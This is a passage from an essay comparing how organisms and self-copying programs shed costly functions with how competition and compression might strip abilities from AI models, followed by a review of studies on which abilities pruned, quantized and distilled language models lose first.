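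After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length. RNA now accumulated 2.6 times as fast as at the start, and because each strand was only 17% as long, the number of strands grew about 15 times as fast (2.6 / 0.17).

Random fragments of the original strand cannot complete the copying, so only some short pieces could win. According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. The review also describes a second experiment, in which the tubes contained a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three small mutations and replicated better with the chemical present. Selection for speed could thus remove old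 abilities, but it could also produce a new one when the tube contained an obstacle to copying.

### Short programs that borrow code

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The programs took turns on the processor, and random errors changed some of the copies. When the memory was nearly full, the system deleted old programs, starting with those that had made the most mistakes. If every program gets the same processor time per turn, a shorter one can copy itself more often.

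In Tierra, one error turned the marker for the start of a program's copying code into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without any copying code. These offspring could still reproduce by using the copying code of a complete program nearby, because programs could run each other's code but not overwrite it. When complete programs became scarce, most of the short ones could not reproduce and died. The complete programs then recovered, and the cycle began again.

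Some complete programs evolved immunity to the short programs that ran their copying code. Others evolved a way to take over the short programs' processor time and drove them to extinction. Some of this second group's descendants then shrank to 61 instructions, but could copy themselves only when a similar program lay next to them in memory.

In *Evolutionary Optimization* (Ray, 1995), the smallest self-copying program had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles per copy, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions, however long they continued. Another program, with 36 instructions, copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one. It used six cycles per instruction copied, the same as the smallest program, compared with ten for the ancestor. *Increasing Complexity*, another of Ray's pages on Tierra, notes that the 36-instruction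 program's algorithm was much more complex than the ancestor's but took up less than half the space. Pressure to save computing can therefore produce more elaborate methods as well as simpler ones.

The shrinking also depended on how Ray divided processor time. When programs got time in proportion to their length, they stayed close to 80 instructions long for a long period, and then programs of about 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. An employer who reimbursed all of a worker's computing costs would similarly remove the pressure on workers to shrink.

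### Cheap genomes in the ocean

*Pelagibacter ubique* is the best-known natural example of a cell that needs few resources to copy itself. This bacterium belongs to SAR11, a group that makes up about a quarter of all microbial cells in the oceans, and it lives on dissolved organic matter in nutrient-poor water. Giovannoni, Tripp and colleagues (2005), in *Genome Streamlining in a Cosmopolitan Oceanic Bacterium*, found that its genome had 1,308,759 base pairs (the letters of DNA) and 1,354 genes, the fewest then known for any cell that lives independently. Neighboring genes were typically only three letters apart. The bacterium could still make all 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but it seemed unable to make five vitamins, and it had lost most of the genes that other bacteria use to adjust to changing conditions.

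Comparable marine bacteria have genomes three to four times as large and can switch between several ways of living, and some are among the fastest-growing bacteria on record when food is plentiful. *P. ubique* divides about once every two days and does not speed up when researchers add nutrients. Giovannoni and colleagues suggested that the bacteria with larger genomes can exploit sudden pulses of food but copy themselves less efficiently the rest of the time. In Spiegelman's tubes, the RNA that needed the fewest resources to copy was also the fastest, whereas *P. ubique* needs few resources but grows slowly. Customers who pay extra for quick answers at busy times could similarly support minds that would be too expensive for steady work.

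SAR11's small genome may also have made it fragile. *Cell cycle dysregulation of globally important SAR11 bacteria resulting from environmental perturbation* (2026) reports that many of 470 SAR11 genomes lack key genes for controlling the cell cycle, which coordinates DNA copying with cell division. Cameron Thrash, the study's corresponding author, said in a USC Dornsife release that the bacteria may have "evolved themselves into a bit of a trap", because their success in stable water could leave them vulnerable in a more variable ocean.

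Selection can remove a gene merely because copying it uses resources, but the saving is usually so small that chance outweighs it. Giovannoni and colleagues noted that such selection is most likely in very large populations that never shrink drastically. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the sea, meets this condition too. *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus* attributes its small genome to the loss of many genes that each had only a small effect. This parallels McCluskey's warning that tiny disadvantages add up.

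### Functions that neighbours supply

One of the genes *Prochlorococcus* has lost codes for catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Sunlight produces peroxide in seawater, and within hours it can reach a level that kills *Prochlorococcus* growing alone in a laboratory. In the sea, other microbes remove the peroxide to protect themselves. Because it passes through cell membranes almost as easily as water, a cell that clears its own interior also lowers the level outside.

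Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, proposed that many functions disappear in this way. The name refers to the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which players try to avoid but one of them must end up with. The hypothesis applies to functions that take a lot of resources to perform and are "leaky", meaning that some of the benefit unavoidably reaches others. Organisms that lose such a function become beneficiaries of the helpers that still perform it. The helpers may have kept it only because they were the slowest to lose it.

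Dropping the function pays if the resources saved are worth more than the protection lost. If a cell without catalase could not survive alone, the simplest version of the model is

benefit = share of the scarce resource saved  
cost = 1 − (protection received / protection needed)

Catalase contains iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean, and a *Prochlorococcus* cell needs about 0.2% less iron without it. Losing catalase therefore benefits the cell as long as its neighbours supply more than 99.8% of the protection it needs for full growth. Once so many organisms have stopped providing protection that it falls below this level, further losses do more harm than good. Even a 0.2% advantage can spread a mutant quickly through a population that divides daily. Morris and colleagues calculated that one mutant among 10<sup>25</sup> cells could give rise to 99% of the population in less than 125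 years, if the saved iron translated fully into growth.

The microbes that help *Prochlorococcus* can be its competitors. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* found that other photosynthetic microbes in the same water also remove peroxide, and suggested that they contributed indirectly to the rise of *Prochlorococcus*. Nobody can now test whether these competitors were present when *Prochlorococcus* lost the gene.

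Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers buy the functions they give up, but beneficiaries get theirs free. For example, if most AI agents in a market check offers for fraud, swindlers will leave, and an agent that never checks will save computing and lose little. Once too many agents stop checking, the swindlers return, so competition on computing cost would leave the ability to check in a minority of agents. This makes the complete loss of a capacity less likely, but only if the whole community suffers when the capacity becomes rare, so a love of music would not be protected unless other minds depended on somebody having it.

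Bacteria that live inside insects have lost far more. Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, studied 149 species of planthoppers, small insects that feed on plant sap. Sap contains too few amino acids, and bacteria inside the insects make the missing ones. One of these bacteria, *Vidania*, has lived in planthoppers for about 263 million years. Its ancestor had at least 169 genes with known functions and could make seven amino acids. In two insect lineages, its genome has independently shrunk to about 50,000 base pairs, roughly a tenth of the smallest genome that engineers have designed for a free-living bacterium. These two strains retain 68 and 62 protein-coding genes with known functions, and both make only one amino acid, the same one.

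The largest gene losses coincided with the arrival of other microbes, the replacement of old partners or a change in the insect's way of life. Michalik and colleagues found no case of either of the two ancient bacteria they studied gaining a gene. An organism that lives by supplying one product to one host can apparently lose nearly all its other genes, and has no easy way to regain them.

These bacteria are weaker evidence about competition on cost because chance probably caused many of the losses. An insect passes only a limited number of bacteria to its offspring, so harmful deletions can spread by luck. Morris and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers started each day's *Salmonella* culture from a single cell. The bacteria lost many genes, often to their disadvantage. In a long experiment with *Escherichia coli*, by contrast, about five million cells survived each daily transfer.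 The same large deletion arose in all 12 populations and gave an advantage of about 1%. AI developers create a similar bottleneck when they derive a family of models from one parent. If the parent happened to lack an ability, the whole family will lack it too, even if keeping it would have taken almost no computation.

### The energy cost of eyes and brains

Nervous tissue is closer to minds than genes are, and it uses a lot of energy. The Mexican tetra, a small fish, has a sighted form that lives in rivers and an eyeless form that lives in caves. A team at Lund University measured the oxygen consumption of the eyes and the parts of the brain that process vision (National Geographic, *How This Cave-Dwelling Fish Lost Its Eyes to Evolution*, 2015). *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (2015) reports that sight accounts for 15% of resting metabolism in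 a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish. The share falls because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body.

Cavefish save even more energy by having no daily rhythm in their metabolism. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, measured the metabolism of river and cave forms of the fish as they swam at a fixed speed. The river fish used more energy during daytime hours, even in constant darkness, but the cavefish did not. With each form in its natural light conditions, the cavefish used 27% less energy than the river fish. A rhythm that prepares an animal for daylight is useless in a cave, and losing it does not require losing an organ.

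Eyes use a lot of energy, but that does not prove that selection removed them to save it. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* notes that few studies have tested whether these caves are actually short of food, and that Breder, perhaps the most experienced observer of the fish in caves, doubted it. In permanent darkness, mutations that damage the eyes do no harm, so they can also accumulate by chance. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* describes a cave fish that lost its eyes but still senses its surroundings in the dark with an electric field. Producing such a field can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. The cave fish produced stronger fields, on average, than relatives living nearby at the surface, which suggests that they had enough food and that saving energy was not the main reason they lost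 their eyes.

The expensive-tissue hypothesis extends the same argument to whole brains. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler asked how humans can fuel a brain that makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. The whole body doesn't use much more energy at rest than expected for a mammal of its size. They pointed out that the human gut, which also uses a lot of energy, is unusually small for a primate, and proposed that better food allowed the gut to shrink and so freed energy for the brain.

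In 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues tested what happens when brain size changes within one species, which comparisons between species cannot show. They let pairs of guppies breed, weighed the parents' brains, and continued each line with the offspring of the parents whose brains were largest or smallest for their body size. After two generations, brain size in the two sets of lines differed by about 9%. Large-brained females were better at learning to tell two symbols from four to get food. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts, especially in males, and produced about a fifth fewer young in their first brood.

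The animal-behaviour researchers Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that one learning test could show better cognition in general. In a later experiment, Kotrschal and colleagues put guppies into artificial streams with a predatory fish. Large-brained females survived better than small-brained females, but large-brained males had no such advantage over small-brained males. A large brain therefore helped some of the fish in danger, even though it was a burden for fish that were safe and well fed.

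Other researchers have challenged the proposed trade-off between brain and gut. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared 100 species of mammals in 2011 and found no tendency for larger brains to go with smaller guts once they allowed for body size and fat. Species with larger brains tended to have smaller fat reserves, which suggests that using a larger brain to find food and storing energy as fat are alternative ways to avoid starvation. Herman Pontzer and colleagues reported in 2016 that humans use about 400 more kilocalories a day than chimpanzees and bonobos of the same size. If so, our ancestors met part of the brain's energy needs by taking in more energy, without having to shrink another organ.

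### Why large brains evolved at all

Brains use a lot of energy, so selection should have kept them small unless they provided a valuable benefit. They may help animals deal with new or complicated situations. The press release *Will our future brains be smaller?* (2008) describes a model, built by Pete Trimmer's team at the University of Bristol, with one decision system that acted quickly but inaccurately and another that gathered information first. The quick system did better when the threat of attack was high, while the slow one did better in rare situations and in those with many conflicting cues, such as social life. The model suggests that mammals keep both systems because they face both kinds of situation.

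Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 attempts to introduce birds to new regions and reported in 2005 that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. But large-brained birds also differ from others in diet and lifespan, so the comparison can't show that brain size itself caused their success.

Social competition could favor much larger brains. If the main problem is outwitting rivals, a larger brain in one animal makes larger brains more useful to the others. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar argued in the 1990s that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, because they have more relationships to keep track of. But when Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017, diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters,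 perhaps because fruit is harder to find.

In Tierra, parasites helped larger programs survive. Ray started a population with 20 sizes of complete programs and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting population, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite. In a market full of fraud and hacking, some minds might similarly stay larger than their ordinary work requires.

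A third explanation for large brains is that they make it possible to learn valuable skills. A person may need twenty years to become a good hunter or surgeon and then has decades to benefit from the skill. With copyable workers, an owner can concentrate learning in a few minds, as with curiosity, and copy the result. Suppose a worker costs $1 an hour to run and the ability to learn on the job adds 50 cents. An owner of 1,000 workers pays $1,500 an hour if all can learn, and $1,000.50 if one can and the rest are copies that the owner updates from time to time. In an animal, the brain that learns must also do the work later, so evolution could not separate the two in this way. Most language models already follow the second arrangement, learning during training and keeping their weights fixed while they serve customers. The owner saves less if each job requires local knowledge that no central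 learner can collect.

### How far the pattern carries over to AI models

In most of these cases, organisms lost functions that were no longer useful or whose benefits their surroundings already supplied, and kept the functions they used constantly. They kept functions for dealing with change where change was frequent, as in marine bacteria that live on pulses of food, but SAR11 lost many of these functions in stable water.

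Selection preserves an ability that is useful only in emergencies if emergencies are frequent enough, and how frequent they must be depends on how much the ability slows copying. Suppose that minds without the ability make 1% more copies per round, and that each emergency destroys 90% of them but none of the minds that have it. After G rounds without an emergency, the minds without the ability have grown by a factor of 1.01<sup>G</sup> relative to the others, and the emergency then divides their number by ten. The two effects balance at 231 rounds. The ability spreads over time if emergencies come more often than that, and otherwise becomes ever rarer, despite the 90% loss that each emergency causes among minds without it.

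AI models differ from organisms in ways that could weaken this pattern or strengthen it. Developers, like animal breeders, can look ahead, and may keep an expensive safeguard because they expect an attack. They can also restore a lost ability, whereas *Vidania* seems never to have regained a gene. But developers can also remove things that evolution could not. Some Tierra runs stopped at programs of 27 or 30 instructions because no small change led to the better design with 22. An engineer could write the shorter program directly, so a capacity that survives in animals because small steps cannot remove it would have less protection in software.

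Saved copies make lost abilities recoverable, provided that somebody notices the loss and still has the file. Spiegelman's team froze samples throughout the experiment and could regrow the RNA from any of those stages. But if they had put the full-length RNA back under the same conditions, it would presumably have shrunk again. Similarly, restoring a model's ability from a stored copy doesn't make that ability worth its cost in the market where it was lost. Stored copies are most useful after a sudden change, when owners can restore an older and more versatile model within hours, although the change will already have done some damage.

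Selection on models is also much coarser than selection on the marine bacterium *Prochlorococcus*, which has some 10<sup>25</sup> competing cells. A saving of 0.2% could decide which of those cells prevailed. Language models run in many copies but come in relatively few versions, and buyers choose among the versions by large differences in price, quality and reputation. An ability that uses 0.2% more computing could last for years in a popular model because nobody is selecting on so small a difference. It would be at risk only if a developer set out to find such savings.

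Compression is a search of that kind, and the sample of text that guides pruning is like a stable environment. If the biological pattern carries over, compressed models should keep the abilities constantly needed for that sample and lose those rarely needed.

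## Experiments on which abilities compressed models lose first

Several teams have compressed language models and measured how much of each ability remained. Some found that the models lost facts first, while others found that they kept facts longest. The usual measure is retention, the compressed model's test score divided by the original's. A model whose score falls from 80% to 60% has a retention of 75%.

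### Facts first or reasoning first

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, compared how pruning affects a model's recall of facts and its use of information in the prompt. They pruned models of up to 33 billion parameters and tested them on trivia questions. The models could lose 30% to 40% of their weights before accuracy fell by more than 5%, or 50% to 60% if the prompt included a passage containing the answer. When the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the facts, so that the models could not rely on memory, they could lose 70%. They could also lose 60% to 70% and still work out a rule from 32 examples in the prompt. Jin and colleagues suggested that each additional fact takes up more parameters, whereas one small mechanism may be enough to learn from any prompt.

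Three years later, von Rad, Cao and Geiger found almost the opposite in *UNICOMP* (2026). They tested seven compression methods on more than 40 data sets, mainly with LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the LLaMA model's retention, in percent, under three of the methods. Wanda is a pruning method that uses sample text to decide which weights matter. GPTQ is a quantization method that offsets the errors from rounding some weights by adjusting the weights not yet rounded. Minitron-Depth is a version with half the layers, which its developers then trained by distillation.

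| Method | Knowledge | Languages and bias | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 84 | 68 | 40 | 73 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits per weight | 100 | 90 | 81 | 89 |
| Minitron-Depth | 92 | 66 | 47 | 49 |

The Qwen model lost less, keeping 90% of its knowledge score and 79% of its reasoning score after Wanda removed half its weights.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right, while most of the reasoning tests required a written answer. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects with four options per question, Wanda reduced the LLaMA model's score from 61% to 41%. The model kept 66% of its original score, but only 43% after subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it kept 25%.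 On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, its score fell from 33% to 23%, an apparent retention of 70%, although the pruned model did no better than guessing. The correction hardly changes the result for Minitron-Depth, which kept 99% of its above-chance score on MMLU and 39% of its score on GSM8K.

The loss in other languages also depends on the method. Half of that column measures how well a model detects social bias. On a multilingual version of MMLU alone, retention under Wanda was 73%, which is higher than on the English test. Retention was 88% under GPTQ, compared with 100% in English, and 76% for Minitron-Depth, compared with 99% in English. Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text.

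The sample text used to guide pruning can affect which abilities a model keeps. After pruning with the SparseGPT method and the usual sample, ordinary web text, the LLaMA model solved 37% of GSM8K problems, down from 77%. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, the pruned model solved 55% and kept its knowledge. Some of these questions came from GSM8K's own collection, so the gain may be smaller on less familiar problems. Changing the sample did not noticeably help quantized models.

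Von Rad and colleagues suspect that compressed models retain knowledge so well because researchers usually check new compression methods on knowledge tests. Methods that preserve MMLU scores get published and used, and nobody notices what else they damage. If so, selection is acting on the methods rather than on the models. Ability scores are also a poor guide to a model's dispositions. Across 17 combinations of method and model, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04.

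### A common order for short answers

In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) tested how much the loss of an ability depends on the task and how much on the damage. They damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were the compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ.

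Each model did 16 tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities, copying nonsense words and answering questions from standard tests. It gave each answer in four formats: choosing from a list, writing the bare answer, writing the answer inside a JSON template (a pattern of brackets and quotation marks that other software can read), and writing the answer twice with a comma in between. Wang and Bagci recorded their predictions and the thresholds for success before each main test.

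Their decay equation first removes the effect of guessing. If accuracy on a task is a₀ before the damage and a after it, and guessing would give k, the share of ability left is

c = (a − k) / (a₀ − k)

This share then falls according to

c ≈ e<sup>−n × h</sup>

where h is the strength of the damage, the same for every task, and n is the fragility of one task in one answer format. For two tasks with fragilities of 0.5 and 2, the equation gives the following shares.

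| Strength of damage (h) | Left of the task with n = 0.5 | Left of the task with n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 1 | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 37% | 2% |

A harsher method moves the model down the table, but performance on the second task always drops more. Within a single model and method, the equation explained 70% to 93% of the variation under the three compression methods and somewhat more under most of the random damage.

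Wang and Bagci found that the tasks' fragilities were mostly similar across different kinds of damage, without which the equation would be of little use. Within a model, the tasks' fragilities under two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between compression and random damage, the median was 0.875. Fragilities were also correlated across models, at 0.92 under Wanda and 0.93 under SparseGPT. These two methods choose which weights to remove by their effect on sample text, yet they damaged the tasks in nearly the same order as random damage did. The sample was general web text, so this does not rule out the effect of specialised samples that von Rad and colleagues found.

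Three properties predicted the order in which abilities failed. One is the original model's margin on a task, which Wang and Bagci measured as the difference between the log-probabilities of the right answer and the most likely wrong one. A margin of 3 means that the right answer is about 20 times as probable. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. The original accuracy predicted the order less well in six of seven models, since a model can answer every question correctly by a margin so narrow that a small disturbance changes the answer. Fragility fell roughly with the square of the margin, so a task with twice the margin decayed about a quarter as fast.

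Within a task, less familiar facts tended to disappear first. Wang and Bagci counted how often each capital appeared with its country in Dolma, an open collection of training text, and how often the answers to a set of science questions appeared. These counts had median correlations of 0.42 and 0.38 with how well the facts survived. For codes that the model only had to find in the prompt, the correlation was 0.08. The familiarity of the answer mattered more than that of the question, since how often a country appeared made little difference after they controlled for how often its capital did. People with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys knowledge of words and things, also lose unfamiliar items first.

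The amount a model has to produce had the largest effect. Compared with choosing an answer from a list, writing a bare answer was typically 1.4 times as fragile under compression, using the JSON template 2.1 times, and writing the answer twice 6.5 times. At moderate damage, 83% of the wrong responses in this last format broke the required pattern, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. The share of ability left differed by 42 percentage points between the two ends of the format scale, compared with 33 for security and 17 for familiarity.

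A developer could use this regularity to forecast losses. Wang and Bagci predicted a compressed model's accuracy on twelve tasks from the fragilities under random damage and a short test of the model on four other tasks. Their typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, compared with 20 to 21 points when they assumed that every ability declines equally. Fragilities from other model families worked almost as well as the model's own.

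The order in which models lose abilities is not always consistent. Under GPTQ quantization, the order in one model hardly matched the order in another, with a median correlation of 0.095. Wang and Bagci also tested four models on reasoning, programming, following instructions and calling software functions, which all require longer answers. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same rank under noise and under Wanda pruning, fewer than the three quarters they had predicted. Reasoning became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models.

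### No fixed order in mathematics, code and question answering

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, found that the order in which abilities decline differs between models. They compressed twelve public models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. Instead of counting right answers, they measured loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token of a reference answer. A rise of 0.69 means a typical token has become half as probable. The table shows changes in loss for four of the models.

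| Model | Mathematics, 30% pruned | Code, 30% pruned | Questions, 30% pruned | Mathematics, 4 bits | Mathematics, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.79 | +0.13 | +10.73 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.68 | +0.77 | +2.89 | +0.94 | +20.35 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +4.04 | +4.69 | +3.59 | +0.33 | +18.46 |
| OLMo-3-32B | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.68 |

After 30% of the weights were removed, question answering was the most damaged ability in Gemma-4-31B and the least damaged in Gemma-3-27B, while in Qwen3-4B it improved. The amount of damage varied even more than the ranking of abilities. A typical token of a mathematical solution became about 57 times less probable in Gemma-3-27B, but only 1% less probable in OLMo-3-32B, a model of similar size. Larger models in a family were not always more robust. Gemma-3-12B has less than half the parameters of Gemma-3-27B but was damaged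 much less.

Light pruning did little harm, but the damage grew rapidly as more weights were removed. When Cheng and colleagues removed 30% of the weights in Qwen3-4B, its mathematics loss did not change, but it rose by 0.15 at 40%, 1.31 at 50% and 5.00 at 60%. For the Pythia models, a family of smaller research models, they fitted a law in which the rise in mathematics loss is proportional to the share of weights removed, raised to the power 3.75, so removing twice as many weights raises the loss by about 13 times as much. The law held at other training stages for models within the tested range of sizes, but each new model family or pruning method needed its own coefficients.

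Quantization had a threshold below which the loss rose sharply. At 8 and 6 bits, the loss stayed within 0.01 of its value before quantization. At 4 bits, it rose by a few tenths in most large models and by more in many small ones. At 3 bits, it rose by 4.6 to 28 in 12 of 14 models (the original twelve and two that Cheng and colleagues added). Each weight has 7 possible values at 3 bits, compared with 15 at 4 bits, so the rounding steps are more than twice as wide. The loss rose less at 3 bits when smaller groups of weights had their own step size.

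Cheng and colleagues measured these thresholds with simple methods, rounding each weight to the nearest value and mostly pruning the weights closest to zero. When they used the pruning method Wanda on Qwen3-4B, removing 60% of the weights raised the mathematics loss by 0.61, compared with 5.00 under the simpler pruning method. A buyer who tried only the simpler method would therefore greatly overestimate how many weights the model needs.

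### How both results can be right

The two studies used different measures, and a model's loss can change when its accuracy does not. Suppose compression lowers the probability a model assigns to a right answer from 90% to 60%. The model still answers correctly, but its loss on that question rises by 0.41. If the probability of another right answer rises from 2% to 10%, the loss falls by 1.6 although the model is still wrong. A similar effect may explain why question answering seemed to improve. Cheng and colleagues found that four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B gave no more correct answers even though their loss on questions fell.

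The tasks also differed. Many of Cheng and colleagues' reference answers were complete mathematical solutions and programs, and Wang and Bagci also found no stable order for long answers. A small change can reverse a ranking of only three abilities, and neighbouring tasks can easily swap places even when the correlation across 16 tasks is 0.9.

Much of the disagreement among earlier studies comes from how they scored answers. Wang and Bagci examined 20 of these studies and recalculated 13 rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine of the rankings, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once they subtracted the effect of guessing or compared answers in the same format. They also found that "recall of facts" covers abilities that differ widely in how well they survive compression. Models lost the capitals of well-known countries among the last, while knowledge questions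 from MMLU were more fragile than the average task. Jin and colleagues' models had to write trivia answers from memory, which combines less familiar facts with a more fragile format, while the models in *UNICOMP* only had to pick an option.

The evidence that compressed models lose abilities in a common order is therefore good for short answers and weak for long ones. Much paid work consists of long tasks, which limits how well this evidence can predict the abilities that competition would remove. A developer who wants to sell a compressed model for programming still has to test it on writing programs.

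### What a student can learn from its teacher

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts the loss of a distilled student model from the sizes of the student and its teacher and the number of tokens on which each trained. Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. A market full of small models may therefore need teachers of moderate size as well as the best ones.

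Repeating a small amount of training material can also harm a student model. Cheng and colleagues trained students on about 200,000 tokens of a teacher's answers. When they repeated a small set of answers about twelve times, the loss on questions rose by 0.29 in the smallest student and 4.85 in the largest. With nine times as much distinct material and the same total number of tokens, the loss fell by about 1 in each. The improvement appeared on new questions from the same test but not on questions from two other tests. Halving the learning rate removed most of the harm to mathematics and code in one student, so the results also depend on the training settings.

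The student's shape affects which abilities it keeps. Besides Minitron-Depth, von Rad and colleagues tested Minitron-Width, which has narrower layers instead of fewer. After the same distillation, the narrower model retained 61% of the original's reasoning score, while the shallower one retained only 47%. Their knowledge scores were close, at 95% and 92%. Reasoning seems to need many successive processing steps, and a model with fewer layers performs fewer of them per token.

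*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which takes more arithmetic but no more parameters. Models with four passes performed far better than models with one, but they could store no more facts. This suggests that reasoning and memory depend at least partly on different resources, so a designer can reduce either ability without reducing the other.

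### How many facts a parameter can hold

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on made-up biographies and found that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appears 100 times. Another team, which used random sequences, estimated 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. A founding year takes about 9 bits, so the model could hold about 1.8 billion of them if it stored nothing else.

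According to the survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a model can still hold 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when its weights have 8 bits each. Reducing a 16-bit model to 8 bits therefore halves its memory without reducing the number of facts it can hold, but removing half its parameters would reduce that number. Going much lower than 8 bits is less useful, because a 2-bit weight would have no room for anything besides facts.

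Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained tiny models on sets of random facts to find the smallest model that could learn a whole set without a mistake. As the set grew from 45 facts to 49,920, the necessary width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token) grew only logarithmically, by the same small amount each time the number of facts doubled.

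Two features of the experiment make large savings in practice uncertain. Basareh and colleagues showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times, which would be far too expensive for a large collection of text. Their main parameter count also leaves out the table that holds a row of numbers for every person, place or thing, and this table grows with their number.

Models in actual use follow the older rule more closely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions about facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure scientists. The logarithm of a model's size explained 91% of the variation in scores. At a given size, newer models gained only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If knowledge had become as compressible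 as other abilities, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. In reasoning, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023.

Li discarded questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filtering removes some errors, but it also makes the scores track model size more closely. The lack of improvement over time is harder to explain by the filtering.

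Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token. Storing facts therefore requires memory but doesn't necessarily require much computation. Cheap memory would help a mind keep its facts even if processing stayed expensive.

Model size matters most for rare facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. Across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of scholarly works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. Quality followed an S-shaped curve in the sum of the logarithms of these two quantities, so plenty of text on a topic can make up for a smaller model. The models could choose which works to name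 and probably named famous ones, so the scores overstate how much of each field they knew.

### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A small model could do without many stored facts if it can look them up. Rare facts are good ones to look up, since a model seldom needs them and can easily specify them. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that this can work, since pruned models could still use a passage long after they could no longer answer without one. The researchers therefore recommended leaving facts to a separate retrieval system.

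Reading passages also takes computing. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters answers a question from memory, and the question and answer together take 100 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 14 trillion operations. A model with 7 billion parameters does the same amount of arithmetic if it also reads 900 tokens of passages, though it still needs only a tenth of the memory. If it reads a 5,000-token document for every question, it does about five times as much arithmetic as the large model.

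The small model also has to detect when it needs to look something up. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models gave fluent wrong answers and that their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. A model could search every time, but many of those searches would be unnecessary. And some facts are useful because they come to mind unprompted. A doctor who has never heard that two drugs interact has no reason to search for the interaction, and so may not check the dose.

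Compression can cause errors in the search request itself, which usually has to follow an exact template. In Wang and Bagci's test of function calls, 68% of the errors caused by compression were formatting errors, and in 77% of those the model had named the right function and inputs. Other software could repair many such requests with little computation, so this problem looks easier to fix than misplaced confidence.

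Some facts that a model seems to have lost are still stored in it. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models recall more facts when they reason before answering, and that less capable models gain more from doing so. An owner can therefore use extra reasoning tokens to make up for having fewer parameters, but only for facts that the model has stored.

### Damaged models and models trained small

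Pruning a trained model tells us more about how many weights an ability needs when the ability survives than when it disappears. If a model can still learn from examples after losing 60% of its weights, the remaining 40% are enough for that ability. If it can no longer solve mathematics problems, another model of the same size might still solve them, because pruning removes parts of a solution that training had spread over the whole network. A small model trained from scratch can learn a more compact solution.

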